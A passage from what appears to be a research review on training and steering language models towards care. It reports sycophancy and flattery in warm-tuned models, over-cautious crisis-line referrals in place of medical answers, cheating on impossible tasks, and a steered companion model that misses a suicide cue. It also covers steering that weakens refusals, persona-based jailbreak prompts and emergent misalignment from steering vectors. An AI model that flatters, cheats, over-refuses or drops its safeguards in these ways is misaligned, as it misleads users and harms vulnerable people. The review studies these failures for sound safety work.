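Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using a different control. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained models on the original replies as well as on warm ones. The models trained on the original replies deteriorated about as much as the warm models, or more. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.74 to 0.65 on a test of misconceptions with either kind of training. On arithmetic, it dropped from 0.39 to 0.25 after training on the original replies but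 scored 0.41 after training on the warm ones.

This shows that fine-tuning on such conversations can do damage even without warmth, but not that it caused the errors in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, which could do more general damage. They also tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which give a model little chance to soften a correction. But the cold control isn't neutral, because a direct style might improve accuracy and hide some damage from the training. Adding a control with an unchanged tone to the original experiment would show whether the fine-tuning itself caused the errors.

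Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of tone better in a second experiment. They built a smaller dataset with questions similar to those in the tests, and had GPT-4o answer each question twice, once in a warm tone and once in a tone suited to the task: direct for mathematics, firm for users seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table gives the models' scores for honesty, meaning whether they stick to what they believe when pressured to say otherwise.

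| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Constant warmth lowered honesty in all three models, so the paper's own results don't fully rule out empathy as a cause. Each score comes from 125 questions, so the 0.07 gap between the two versions of DeepSeek could be chance, but the other two gaps are probably too large for that. The firm replies also taught the second version to disagree, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

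Flattery was harder to remove. In Llama, task-suited tone raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, so about nine in ten were still sycophantic. Shi and colleagues also rewarded empathy directly in one reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-7B, which raised empathy but lowered factual recall and honesty.

### Separating warmth from flattery

Warmth and flattery often rise together. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that nine of 13 models became more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters. In GPT-OSS-20B, sycophancy tended to fall as the characters became more agreeable, with a correlation of −0.475.

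One way to reduce flattery is to add scrutiny without reducing warmth. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes work that steered models with persona vectors for doubt and scrutiny. These vectors reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as a purpose-built vector did, and the models stayed accurate when the user was right. The persona direction was also largely independent of the sycophancy direction. A developer could try combining such a vector with one for care, though the model might then be sceptical even when comforting people.

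Warmth and flattery are harder to separate when there is no correct answer, such as when a user describes a plan to leave a job. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire that people or models can use to rate replies in such cases. Raters tended to view excitement, one part of sycophancy, favourably, and according to the paper, the same qualities may make a model seem both understanding and sycophantic. Judging a steered model by whether users say it feels caring could therefore reward flattery.

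### Why a warm style is not the same as care

Ibrahim and colleagues define a warm reply as one that leads users to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability. They had GPT-4o rewrite training replies with expressions of empathy, words such as "we", informal phrasing and validating language. They measured warmth by how closely text resembled the words of a friend or mentor rather than those of a stranger or examiner. A model can write this way without working out what a user needs. Validating language is also close to flattery, although the researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve each reply's meaning and accuracy.

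Someone who feels low and asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a correct answer. A model that makes more mistakes for sad users than for others has become less caring, however kind it sounds. The study therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses by adopting a warm style. Training a model to give weight to people's needs instead might not reduce accuracy, and might even improve it where the person needs it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

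Evidence from steering gives reason to doubt that making a model caring would avoid sycophancy entirely. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the "loving" vector from stories about how loving people act, rather than from a friendly writing style, and steering with it still increased sycophancy. That vector may represent affection more than concern for someone's needs, so a fairer test would use a vector computed from examples of helping, including some where the helper has to disagree.

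If the old man on the kerb insists on an address that the robot's map shows as a car park, a robot trained only for warmth might agree and set off with him. A caring robot would gently tell him that the address looks wrong and call someone who could help.

### Refusals and wider misbehaviour

Steering can change which requests a model refuses even when the steered trait has no obvious connection to refusal. Tang and colleagues audited preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning so that the weights don't learn the trait. They tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on three models. Within each series of steering strengths, scores on a general knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points, and the text stayed coherent, so the usual checks would have missed any change in refusals.

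Steering with the hallucination vector made the models refuse many more harmful requests. On one set of these requests, the share that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Hallucination fell much less, and all three models still scored at least 70% for it at the highest steering strength. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage.

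The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and the safety tests gave mixed results. In Llama, harmful requests succeeded more often on one test (11.9%, up from 8.2%) and slightly less often on another. In Qwen2.5-14B, one test showed no change, a second showed a small improvement, and on a third the model complied with 59% of unsafe requests, up from 42%. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The audit didn't cover care, but adding a callousness vector during fine-tuning will probably change how often a model refuses requests, and developers can't predict whether refusals will rise or fall.

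Warm fine-tuning may also make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Cheung and Yang (2026) report this effect in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. Ibrahim and colleagues found no weakening of refusals, possibly because their test used plainer requests. To counter the effect, Cheung and Yang rewrite the users in the training data as disagreeable people and pair them with warm, calming replies. This gives the model examples of being warm to someone without trying to please them.

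A steering vector can also change behaviour unrelated to the examples used to build it. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built vectors from models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Adding such a vector to an ordinary model made it give harmful answers in unrelated areas. This happened in several model families.

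This result isn't evidence that care vectors cause broad misbehaviour, because nobody would build one from insecure code. But many contrast sets for care include callous or malicious replies, and a sign error or a badly chosen opposite could push the model towards such replies. The result also means that testing a vector only on conversations like those in its contrast set isn't enough.

### Tests to run

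These results suggest the following tests for any model that a developer has steered or trained towards care:

| Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Ask factual questions with and without a sentence expressing sadness | Extra errors for the people who most need help |
| Have the user state a wrong answer | Flattery about facts |
| Have the user state a correct answer and ask the model to check it | Overcorrection, where the model disagrees with everyone |
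| Present a poor personal plan, and score the reply for social sycophancy | Approval of bad decisions that have no single right answer |
| Present a frightening false belief, and score both agreement and harshness | Less flattery at the price of cruelty, or the reverse |
| Ask a medical question in a desperate tone | A referral to a crisis line in place of the answer |
| Set an impossible task, and inspect the work as well as the wording | Cheating that leaves no sign of emotion in the text |
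| Ask the model whether its last attempt succeeded | Inability to recognise failure |
| Give an agent a task with a tempting step that it can't undo | Haste, and harm done without asking |
| Send harmful requests, both plain and disguised, from at least three test sets | Weaker refusals that a single test set would miss |
| Send harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusal of people with legitimate needs |
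| Ask open questions far from the subject of the contrast set | Misbehaviour in unrelated areas |
| Run standard knowledge and arithmetic tests | General damage to the model's abilities |

The crisis-line test comes from another experiment by Shi and colleagues, who put ordinary questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. The medical reasoning score of unmodified Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because the model sometimes recommended crisis support to people who had asked a medical question. But the same messages made models more honest under pressure.

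Developers should run each test on the unmodified model as well for comparison. For steering, they should also test random vectors of the same length, and for fine-tuning, a second copy of the model trained on the same data without the caring tone. They should repeat the tests several times before relying on differences of a few points.

It also helps to test several strengths and read some of the replies at each, because a score can improve when the model stops working properly. Cao and colleagues found that harmful answers became less frequent at high strengths because the text degenerated, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues eliminated cheating only at a strength where the model misread its own test results.

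## How long the trait lasts

A model can pass all of these tests and still lose the trait later. A long conversation may shift it away from its usual character, or a company may fine-tune it for different behavior. A direction computed at one stage of training may also stop working at the next. A trait that survives one of these changes may not survive the others, so a developer has to test each separately.

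### During a conversation

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, move from their default character while people talk to them. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as lawyer, jester and ghost. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high reading along it means the model is behaving like its usual self, and a low reading means it has taken on another character.

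Other language models then played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned them about AI and self-awareness. This happened whichever model played the user.

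Much of what the researchers call drift is a response to the user's latest message rather than a gradual change. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position along the axis. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal financial tips and had gone along with unethical requests. A series of ordinary how-to questions then returned it to its default character, after which it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

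Disclosures of emotional vulnerability were among the messages that moved models furthest out of character. The old man on the kerb is lost and probably frightened, so he is the kind of speaker most likely to have this effect on the robot's model.

Harmful answers were very rare when models stayed close to their default character and became more common further away. But leaving the default isn't harmful in itself. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

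In one of the published conversations, a simulated user tells Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdraws from other people. Qwen promises "I will be with you forever" and misses a possible reference to suicide. Its wording gets warmer as its conduct gets worse. Empathy scores might well have risen throughout the conversation, so this failure could pass a durability test that measures only warmth.

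### Keeping a reading above a floor

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

In this formula, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor. If the reading h · v is above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If the reading is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. In the first toy model, v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), so the reading is 2.6. With a floor of 4, the shortfall is 1.4, so h becomes (3, 1) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 2.12), which has a reading of 4. With a floor of 2, h doesn't change.

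The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the readings from their collection of ordinary and role-played replies. They applied the floor at 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. The emotional intelligence score matters for care because holding a model to its assistant character might have made it colder.

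The researchers chose the floor and the layers using these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well the floor works. The persona prompts worked at least 65% of the time without the floor, so they still worked at least a quarter of the time with it.

When the researchers replayed the conversation about trauma with the floor in place, Qwen still offered support but encouraged the user to turn to other people as well. The replay reused the original user messages, and a real person would have answered the new replies differently, so the replay doesn't show where the conversation would have gone.

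This floor preserves only as much care as the default character has, which seems to vary between models. The traits closest to Llama's default included patient, generous and supportive, while Gemma's included calm and methodical. A developer who has trained care into a model would need to recompute the axis from the new model's replies, or apply the floor to a care direction instead.

### Constant and targeted steering over many turns

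Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a floor for compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B instructions that made it dismissive towards distressed users, then used steering to restore its compassion. They found the steering direction by training a classifier on compassionate and dismissive replies to 50 emotionally difficult messages. It was almost identical to the difference-of-means direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, but the classifier also supplies a threshold m that separates compassionate from dismissive text.

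The researchers compared three methods. In the formulas, ρ is a token's reading, and v again has length 1.

- **Constant steering** adds the same vector to every token.
- **Target steering** acts only on tokens below the threshold and moves them all to a chosen reading s, so h′ = h + (s − ρ)v.
- **Mirror steering** also acts only below the threshold, but pushes a token further the lower it starts, so h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v.

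The next table applies these methods and the floor to three tokens. It uses a constant push of 3, a threshold and floor of 2, a target of 5, and α = 1.

| Reading before | Constant | Floor | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only constant steering changes the third token, which was already compassionate.

A language model scored single replies for compassion from 0 to 100. They averaged 81 under compassionate instructions and 25 under dismissive ones. Under the dismissive instructions, constant steering raised the score to 78, target steering to 75 and mirror steering to 71. The order was reversed for coherence, where mirror steering scored 95, target steering 91 and constant steering 87.

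The researchers then ran 40 ten-turn conversations in which another copy of the model played an emotionally overwhelmed person. All three methods kept compassion up throughout. But the text became less coherent over the ten turns with constant steering, while it stayed coherent with the other two methods. The model also repeated itself from turn to turn most with constant steering and least with mirror steering.

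A plausible reason is that, after a few turns, the conversation already contains several of the model's own compassionate replies, which make further compassion likely even without steering. Constant steering stays at the same strength regardless, so it would be a poor choice for a companion or a care robot, which might talk to the same person for hours.

Selective steering isn't necessarily gentle, though. The target in these conversations lay 24 standard deviations above the average reading of a compassionate reply. (Averages over whole replies vary much less than single tokens do, so this is less extreme than it sounds.)

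This is the most direct evidence that steered compassion can last through a conversation, but the judge scored only wording, so the result concerns expressed empathy. Steering also counteracted a hostile instruction rather than raising the model above its ordinary level of compassion, so a vector meant to make an already kind model kinder might behave differently over ten turns.

### When the steering stops

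Herbster and colleagues left the steering on throughout, while Chebrolu and colleagues tested switching it off partway. In each conversation, Chebrolu's steered Llama model replied twice to another model playing a friend with a problem. Human raters scored the results from 1 to 5.

| First reply | Second reply | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Steered | 3.44 |
| Steered | Unsteered | 3.37 |
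| Unsteered | Steered | 3.16 |
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 3.08 |

Steering the first reply alone did almost as well as steering both. However, each average comes from only 10 to 38 items, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that a steered state carries forward through the model's attention to earlier text, an effect they call representational momentum. There are simpler explanations. The second reply follows a warm first reply, and a model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. The simulated friend was also instructed to open up to a supportive tone and withdraw from a cold one, so a warm first reply changed what the friend said next. Giving the same text to a fresh, unsteered copy of the model would help separate these explanations. If the copy's next reply were equally warm, the text alone would account for the effect.

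The effect of instructions in a prompt also fades. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) compared an empathy prompt with small add-on matrices fine-tuned on empathetic conversations. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini in conversations of 2, 6 and 10 turns. As conversations grew longer, empathy changed more with the prompt, especially in Phi-3-mini, than with the add-ons. The researchers think a long prompt loses influence as more text follows it.

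The scoring models learned from the same patterns of empathy that the add-ons were trained to produce, so the scores favour the add-ons. Constant empathy also isn't always what a user needs. In one example, a user with cancer asks how a type of immunotherapy works. The fine-tuned model gives the technical details and adds, "You're doing an amazing job by educating yourself". Some patients would welcome that, but others would find repeated encouragement patronising.

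### After further fine-tuning

Further training can change a trait even when it is built into the weights. Glass and colleagues tested this on the five models whose replies they had shortened with the amplifying edit. They fine-tuned each model using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, and using reinforcement learning. Both methods changed all the weights, which should be a severe test.

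They measure how much of the edit's effect survives with a ratio they call preservation:

P = (L₀ − L₂) / (L₀ − L₁)

L₀ is the average length of the original model's replies, L₁ the average after the edit, and L₂ the average after the edit and the fine-tuning. A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means replies returned to their original length. A value above 1 means replies became even shorter than they were after the edit alone.

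For Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning, P = (169.8 − 77.4) / (169.8 − 85.1) = 92.4 / 84.7 = 1.09. For Qwen3-14B after supervised fine-tuning, P = (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 4.0 / 13.7 = 0.29.

| Model | Original length (tokens) | After the edit | P after supervised fine-tuning | P after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
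| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | −0.03 | 0.96 |

The effect survived reinforcement learning in every model. After supervised fine-tuning, it survived fully in the three Llama models, mostly disappeared in Qwen and vanished in SOLAR. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the table doesn't show that one generally preserves the effect better than the other. Qwen's low value also makes the loss look larger than it was, because its answers were already so short that the edit removed only 13.7 tokens, and fine-tuning brought back about 10 of them.

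The 1.09 for Llama-3.1-8B overstates how much of the edit's effect survived. Glass and colleagues gave unedited copies the same reinforcement learning, and this alone shortened that model's replies from 169.8 to 131.3 tokens. It is fairer to compare the edited and unedited copies after both have been trained. Their replies differed by 84.7 tokens before training and by 131.3 − 77.4 = 53.9 tokens afterwards, so about 64% of the edit's effect survived. Across all five models, the same calculation gives an average of 0.86, which is still good preservation but lower than the 1.03 from the original formula. The paper doesn't report the length of unedited copies' replies after supervised fine-tuning, so readers can't correct those figures in the same way.

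The study also covered edits that reduce refusals. These lasted well under reinforcement learning but much less well under supervised fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades when the training data works against it. This conclusion fits their comparison of the two traits, but it doesn't explain why SOLAR lost its brevity while the Llama models, trained on the same data, kept theirs. A developer therefore can't rely on results from another model.

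### How behaviour can return while the edit stays

Fine-tuning did not undo the edit in SOLAR, even though the model's answers returned to full length. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited weights write along the steering direction. Across all 20 runs, for both traits, training moved that strength an average of 0.4% of the way back to its original value, and never more than 2%. In SOLAR, the figure was at most 0.1%.

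A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose the original model has a reading of 2 along the brevity direction, and later layers cut 10 tokens from a reply for each unit, or 20 in all. The edit raises the reading to 3, so the model now cuts 30. Fine-tuning on longer replies has to bring the net cut back to 20. It could lower the reading to 2, which would undo the edit, or leave the reading at 3 and strengthen another part of the model that adds 10 tokens. The replies would be the same length either way.

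Nothing in fine-tuning favours reversing the edit, because training adjusts billions of weights to fit its data without any record of which ones were edited. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random directions. But these changes were almost at right angles to the pattern that the edit had altered (average cosine 0.071), so they hardly reversed it. The researchers did not trace which other parts of the model compensated for the edit.

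Inspecting the weights therefore can't replace testing behaviour. After a customer fine-tunes the delivery robot, its maker could find the care edit almost unchanged even though the robot now drives past everyone. Glass and colleagues also suspect that steering again along the old direction might not restore the behaviour, because the behaviour may no longer depend on that direction, but they did not test this. Where possible, they recommend steering at run time instead, since a developer can compute a new vector after each round of training.

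### From early training to the finished model

Directions can last a long time. Vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from the first 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished assistant, although the directions changed considerably as pretraining continued. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and later vectors generally steered the assistant more strongly.

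As pretraining went on, the replies used to compute the "evil" vector became more sadistic. A care vector computed early in pretraining might similarly represent a cruder kind of care than one computed later.

The researchers also applied the vectors after each stage of the assistant's training. Their effect dropped most after preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most early vectors still worked on the finished assistant, but "evil" vectors from the first 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on it.

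A direction for care can last through later training even if the model's disposition, meaning how caring it is without steering, does not. The direction only determines what changes when somebody steers the model along it. Suppose a model's average reading for care is 3 after pretraining and 0 after later training, and the direction hasn't moved. Adding the vector at a strength of 2 raises the reading to 5 in the first case and to 2 in the second. The vector adds the same amount in both cases, but the finished model has lost the trait.

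The results for "evil" show the same gap. In one set of tests, the unsteered model scored 1.5 out of 100 for evil, and steering added about 11 points, so the model had a usable direction for evil but almost no tendency to act on it without steering. Likewise, finding a working care vector in a finished model would reveal little about how caring the model is without steering.

Durable directions are still useful because they may let a developer repair a model. Herbster and colleagues took a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. It scored 46.2% on an honesty test, compared with 56.3% for the original model. Target steering with an honesty vector from the original raised the score to 79.4%. If care worked the same way, the robot's maker could save a care vector before release and apply it after a customer's fine-tuning, but someone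 with a callousness vector could just as easily make the robot less caring.

### How much of this applies to care

Most of this evidence concerns traits other than caring. The fine-tuning results are about brevity and refusal, and the pretraining results are about evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. The Assistant Axis measures how closely a model keeps to its default character. The studies that measured empathy or compassion over several turns all scored the wording of replies. Nobody seems to have tested whether a steered model keeps giving things up for others through a long task, or whether a care vector built into the weights survives further training.

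The closest evidence on how later training affects the trait comes from models that learned compassion from documents, a method the next section compares with steering. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that such a model's score for compassion towards animals fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness data, but was 65.2% after fine-tuning on code. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that training on documents about animals increased compassion towards people, and that the increase survived later instruction training.

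Some of the findings should carry over to care because they don't depend on the trait. Fine-tuning can work around any edit, since training depends only on the resulting text, and a floor can keep the reading along any direction from dropping. We can only guess whether care would last as well as brevity, but there is reason to expect that it wouldn't. Brevity is simple, and few examples in ordinary training data work against it. Much of that data, however, shows people completing tasks without attending to anyone, and imitating it could gradually teach a model to do the same.

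### A protocol for testing durability

A developer could test a caring trait as follows.

1. **Choose a measure of action and a measure of wording.** For the robot, the first could be the share of simulated runs in which it stops for the lost man, minus the share in which it stops for the man who is only resting. The Empathy-in-Action games would also serve if the model really played them, which it didn't in the tests by Cadile. For wording, score emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations separately, because *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* found that one can rise while another falls.

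2. **Prepare matched copies.** Keep the original model, the caring version, and a version with a random vector of the same length. Each copy goes through every later step.

3. **Run long conversations on several subjects.** Include emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature, since these moved models furthest from their default character, and use coding as a comparison. Repeat the action test after 1, 5, 10 and 15 turns. Score whole conversations as well as single replies. *EMPA* (2026) offers a framework for this, which assesses whether a model's behaviour stays aligned with the user's needs over time. Check separately for repetition and for any encouragement to withdraw from other people.

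4. **Switch the steering off halfway through some conversations.** For a trait in the weights, skip this step.

5. **Fine-tune every copy on several kinds of data.** Use code, general helpfulness data, and data that opposes care, such as the dispatch messages in which drivers ignore everyone. Vary the share of opposing examples, for instance 0, 0.1, 1 and 10%. Glass and colleagues did not vary this share, and they name it as the experiment needed to show how much pressure an edit can withstand.

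6. **Calculate preservation in two ways.** Suppose the robot's score on the action test is as follows:

| Copy | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 |
| Caring | 60 | 30 |

Measured against the original model before fine-tuning, preservation is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, so the robot is now only slightly more helpful than it was before anyone tried to improve it. Measured against the original model after the same fine-tuning, preservation is (30 − 10) / (60 − 20) = 0.5, so half of the added effect survived. The first result matters more to the old man. If the caring version was barely better than the original before fine-tuning, the ratio becomes unstable, and it is better to report the raw scores.

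7. **If the trait has faded, try to restore it at run time.** Add the old vector first, then one computed afresh from the fine-tuned model. If only the new one works, the direction has moved. If neither works, the developer will probably have to train the trait in again.

8. **Repeat the action test on the version that will actually run.** Companies often store a model's weights with less precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Glass and colleagues cite work in which this brought back knowledge that training had removed, and they warn that it might weaken a steering edit too. A delivery robot would quite likely carry such a compressed model.

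## Comparison with training on caring text

A developer can also train a model on text that shows care instead of targeting its activations directly. Earlier sections covered fine-tuning on replies rewritten in a warmer style, which mainly changed how models sound. Two other projects tried to give models a lasting disposition, one by teaching them a character from a written list of principles and the other by training them on documents about animal welfare.

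### From a constitution to a character

AI companies use character training to shape their assistants' personalities, but publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B to take on 11 personas, from humorous to malicious. Two of the personas are relevant to care. The "loving" persona is gentle, validates feelings and has a deep love for all living beings. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.

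The training has five steps:

1. Write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The loving one includes "My conversational tone is calm, patient, and supportive", and the flourishing one "I always do what is best for humanity".
2. Write five user messages that bear on each statement, and have a language model add 45 more. This gives about 500 messages, which the researchers mixed with a general set of instructions.
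3. Have a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, answer every message with the constitution in its prompt. Have the model in training answer the same messages without it.
4. Train the smaller model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own. The researchers call this distillation.
5. Have the distilled model write about its own character, and train it on the results. For each persona, it wrote 10,000 letters, diary entries and other reflections, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers call this introspection.

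Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation. For each reply, let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began. With r₊ for the preferred reply and r₋ for the other, the main part of the loss is

L = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β was 0.1. At the start, both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the caring reply 20 times as likely and the ordinary reply half as likely, r₊ is 3.0, r₋ is −0.7 and the loss falls to 0.53. The formula refers only to the probabilities of texts, so training can rearrange the activations in any way that makes the caring reply more likely.

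The constitution therefore has to define care well, and the loving constitution is mostly about tone. In one published example, a user writes that their grandfather is in hospital and doesn't have much time left. The original Llama model offers condolences and seven suggestions, including palliative care and talking to the rest of the family. After training on the loving constitution, the model offers warmer condolences and asks which memories the user treasures most. Many people would prefer the second reply, but it contains no practical help. Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes manner more than content.

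They also tested which traits the models prefer to show. They gave each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", told it to adopt one without saying which, and had another model guess the choice from the reply. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings of 144 traits from 0.44 to 0.87, so one constitution gave three quite different models similar preferences. The loving constitution made Llama more gentle and contemplative, while the flourishing constitution made it more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic. The flourishing constitution looks like the better starting point for the delivery robot, though it concerns humanity in general more than one lost man.

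### Telling the model to drop its character

The researchers compared four ways of producing each persona: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering, distillation alone, and distillation followed by introspection. They collected replies to 500 user messages, then collected new replies with one of eight instructions added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They used a classifier to identify the persona in each reply, and its F1 score, which is 1 when every identification is correct, to measure how much of the persona remained.

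System prompts were particularly brittle, and models given them often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Full character training had the highest average score, ahead of distillation alone.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply of a conversation and a trained model wrote the next one. The researchers also had a language model judge which of two replies was more coherent. The table gives F1 scores for the second test and the share of these comparisons that full character training won.

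| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after an ordinary first reply, distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after an ordinary first reply, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than with distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

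These figures are averages over all 11 personas, so they don't show how well loving in particular held up.

Steering probably could have done better. The researchers computed the steering vectors from replies to a single prompt, "please talk about anything", and added them across the middle three quarters of the layers. They complain that they had to tune the steering strength by hand, settling on 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. The tuning is a nuisance, but much of that range may reflect the different sizes of the models' activations. Expressing the strength as a share of an activation's usual length, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, would make the numbers easier to compare.

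A high score also may not always be good. One of the eight instructions asks for "a neutral, natural tone and style", and a caring model should follow that preference. The test measures how firmly a model keeps its manner, which is more useful to know when a user is trying to make it cruel than when the user is tired of sympathy.

Lambert (2025) adds in *Opening the black box of character training* that character training is much easier to implement than steering, and that Qwen's personality is harder to change than Llama's or Gemma's. He also helped write the original paper and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which likewise ranks fine-tuning above steering for character, so the three publications amount to one piece of evidence.

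### Outside the chat window

The robot's model would spend most of its time on tasks rather than conversation, and the trained characters weaken during tasks. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested ten of the released personas, including loving. In chat, the classifier's F1 score was 0.86 to 0.94, close to the original results. The score fell to 0.29 to 0.55 when the same models wrote emails during a longer task with tools. Guessing would score about 0.09. A follow-up attributed most of the drop to the task setting and the rest to the email format.

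This result means that a developer can't assume a character trained in chat will carry over when the model is doing a task. It doesn't show that the loving models stopped caring about people, because a plain email can still be caring.

*Side Effects of Character Training* studies the released Qwen models. Language models judged one another's answers to moral dilemmas against each constitution. Training on the loving constitution made the model more loving but lowered its score on the flourishing constitution, which the paper calls "goodness". Training on goodness likewise lowered the score for loving. The two personas closest to care therefore conflicted, at least in this model and with these constitutions.

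The same paper combined three kinds of training (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with prompts for the same three characters. For loving, the training explained 95.2% of the variation in scores and the prompt 4.8%, which suggests that a hostile prompt would not easily undo the loving character. For misalignment, the prompt explained more than the training did.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, but in their results Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after loving training. Llama's score hardly changed and Gemma's rose slightly. Developers should take the Qwen result seriously because warm fine-tuning also reduced accuracy.

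*Context Awareness* reports that, after harmful fine-tuning on corrupted data, all 11 character-trained versions of Qwen gave fewer critically misaligned answers than the ordinary model. Even the humorous and poetic versions did, so the protection can't come from care. The result also doesn't show whether the loving version remained loving.

### Documents that treat animal welfare as normal

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small nonprofit, trained models on documents instead of conversations. Its researchers Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh describe the method in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar texts from a template filled in at random from lists of 50 institutions and 40 subject areas. The main experiments used about 2,500 to 5,400 documents.

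The documents present animal welfare as something that competent institutions routinely consider, and they often repeat phrases such as "welfare considerations". None of them says that anyone should care about animals. Many also claim that empathy for other species arises by itself in AI assistants that have learned to be helpful, honest and harmless. Documents with this link to AI raised compassion more than documents about animal welfare alone.

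Training uses ordinary next-token prediction on the whole text to adjust small matrices added to Llama-3.1-8B. The training text contains no examples of caring replies.

A weakness of this approach is that the training documents contain invented evidence. The template included a request for "realistic statistics", and in one sample document a park in Singapore cuts the displacement of urban foxes by 65%. A model that learns compassion this way may also learn false facts, which seems a poor basis for a trait that should include honesty. Real reports, or stories labelled as fiction, would avoid this problem but might work less well.

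The documents also portray compassion as profitable, describing welfare-conscious projects as more efficient, innovative and sustainable than others. This may teach a model to expect caring to be good for business, but the robot has to stop for the old man even when stopping makes the parcel late. Documents for the robot should describe courier firms that accept some late deliveries in order to help people.

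### What the training changed

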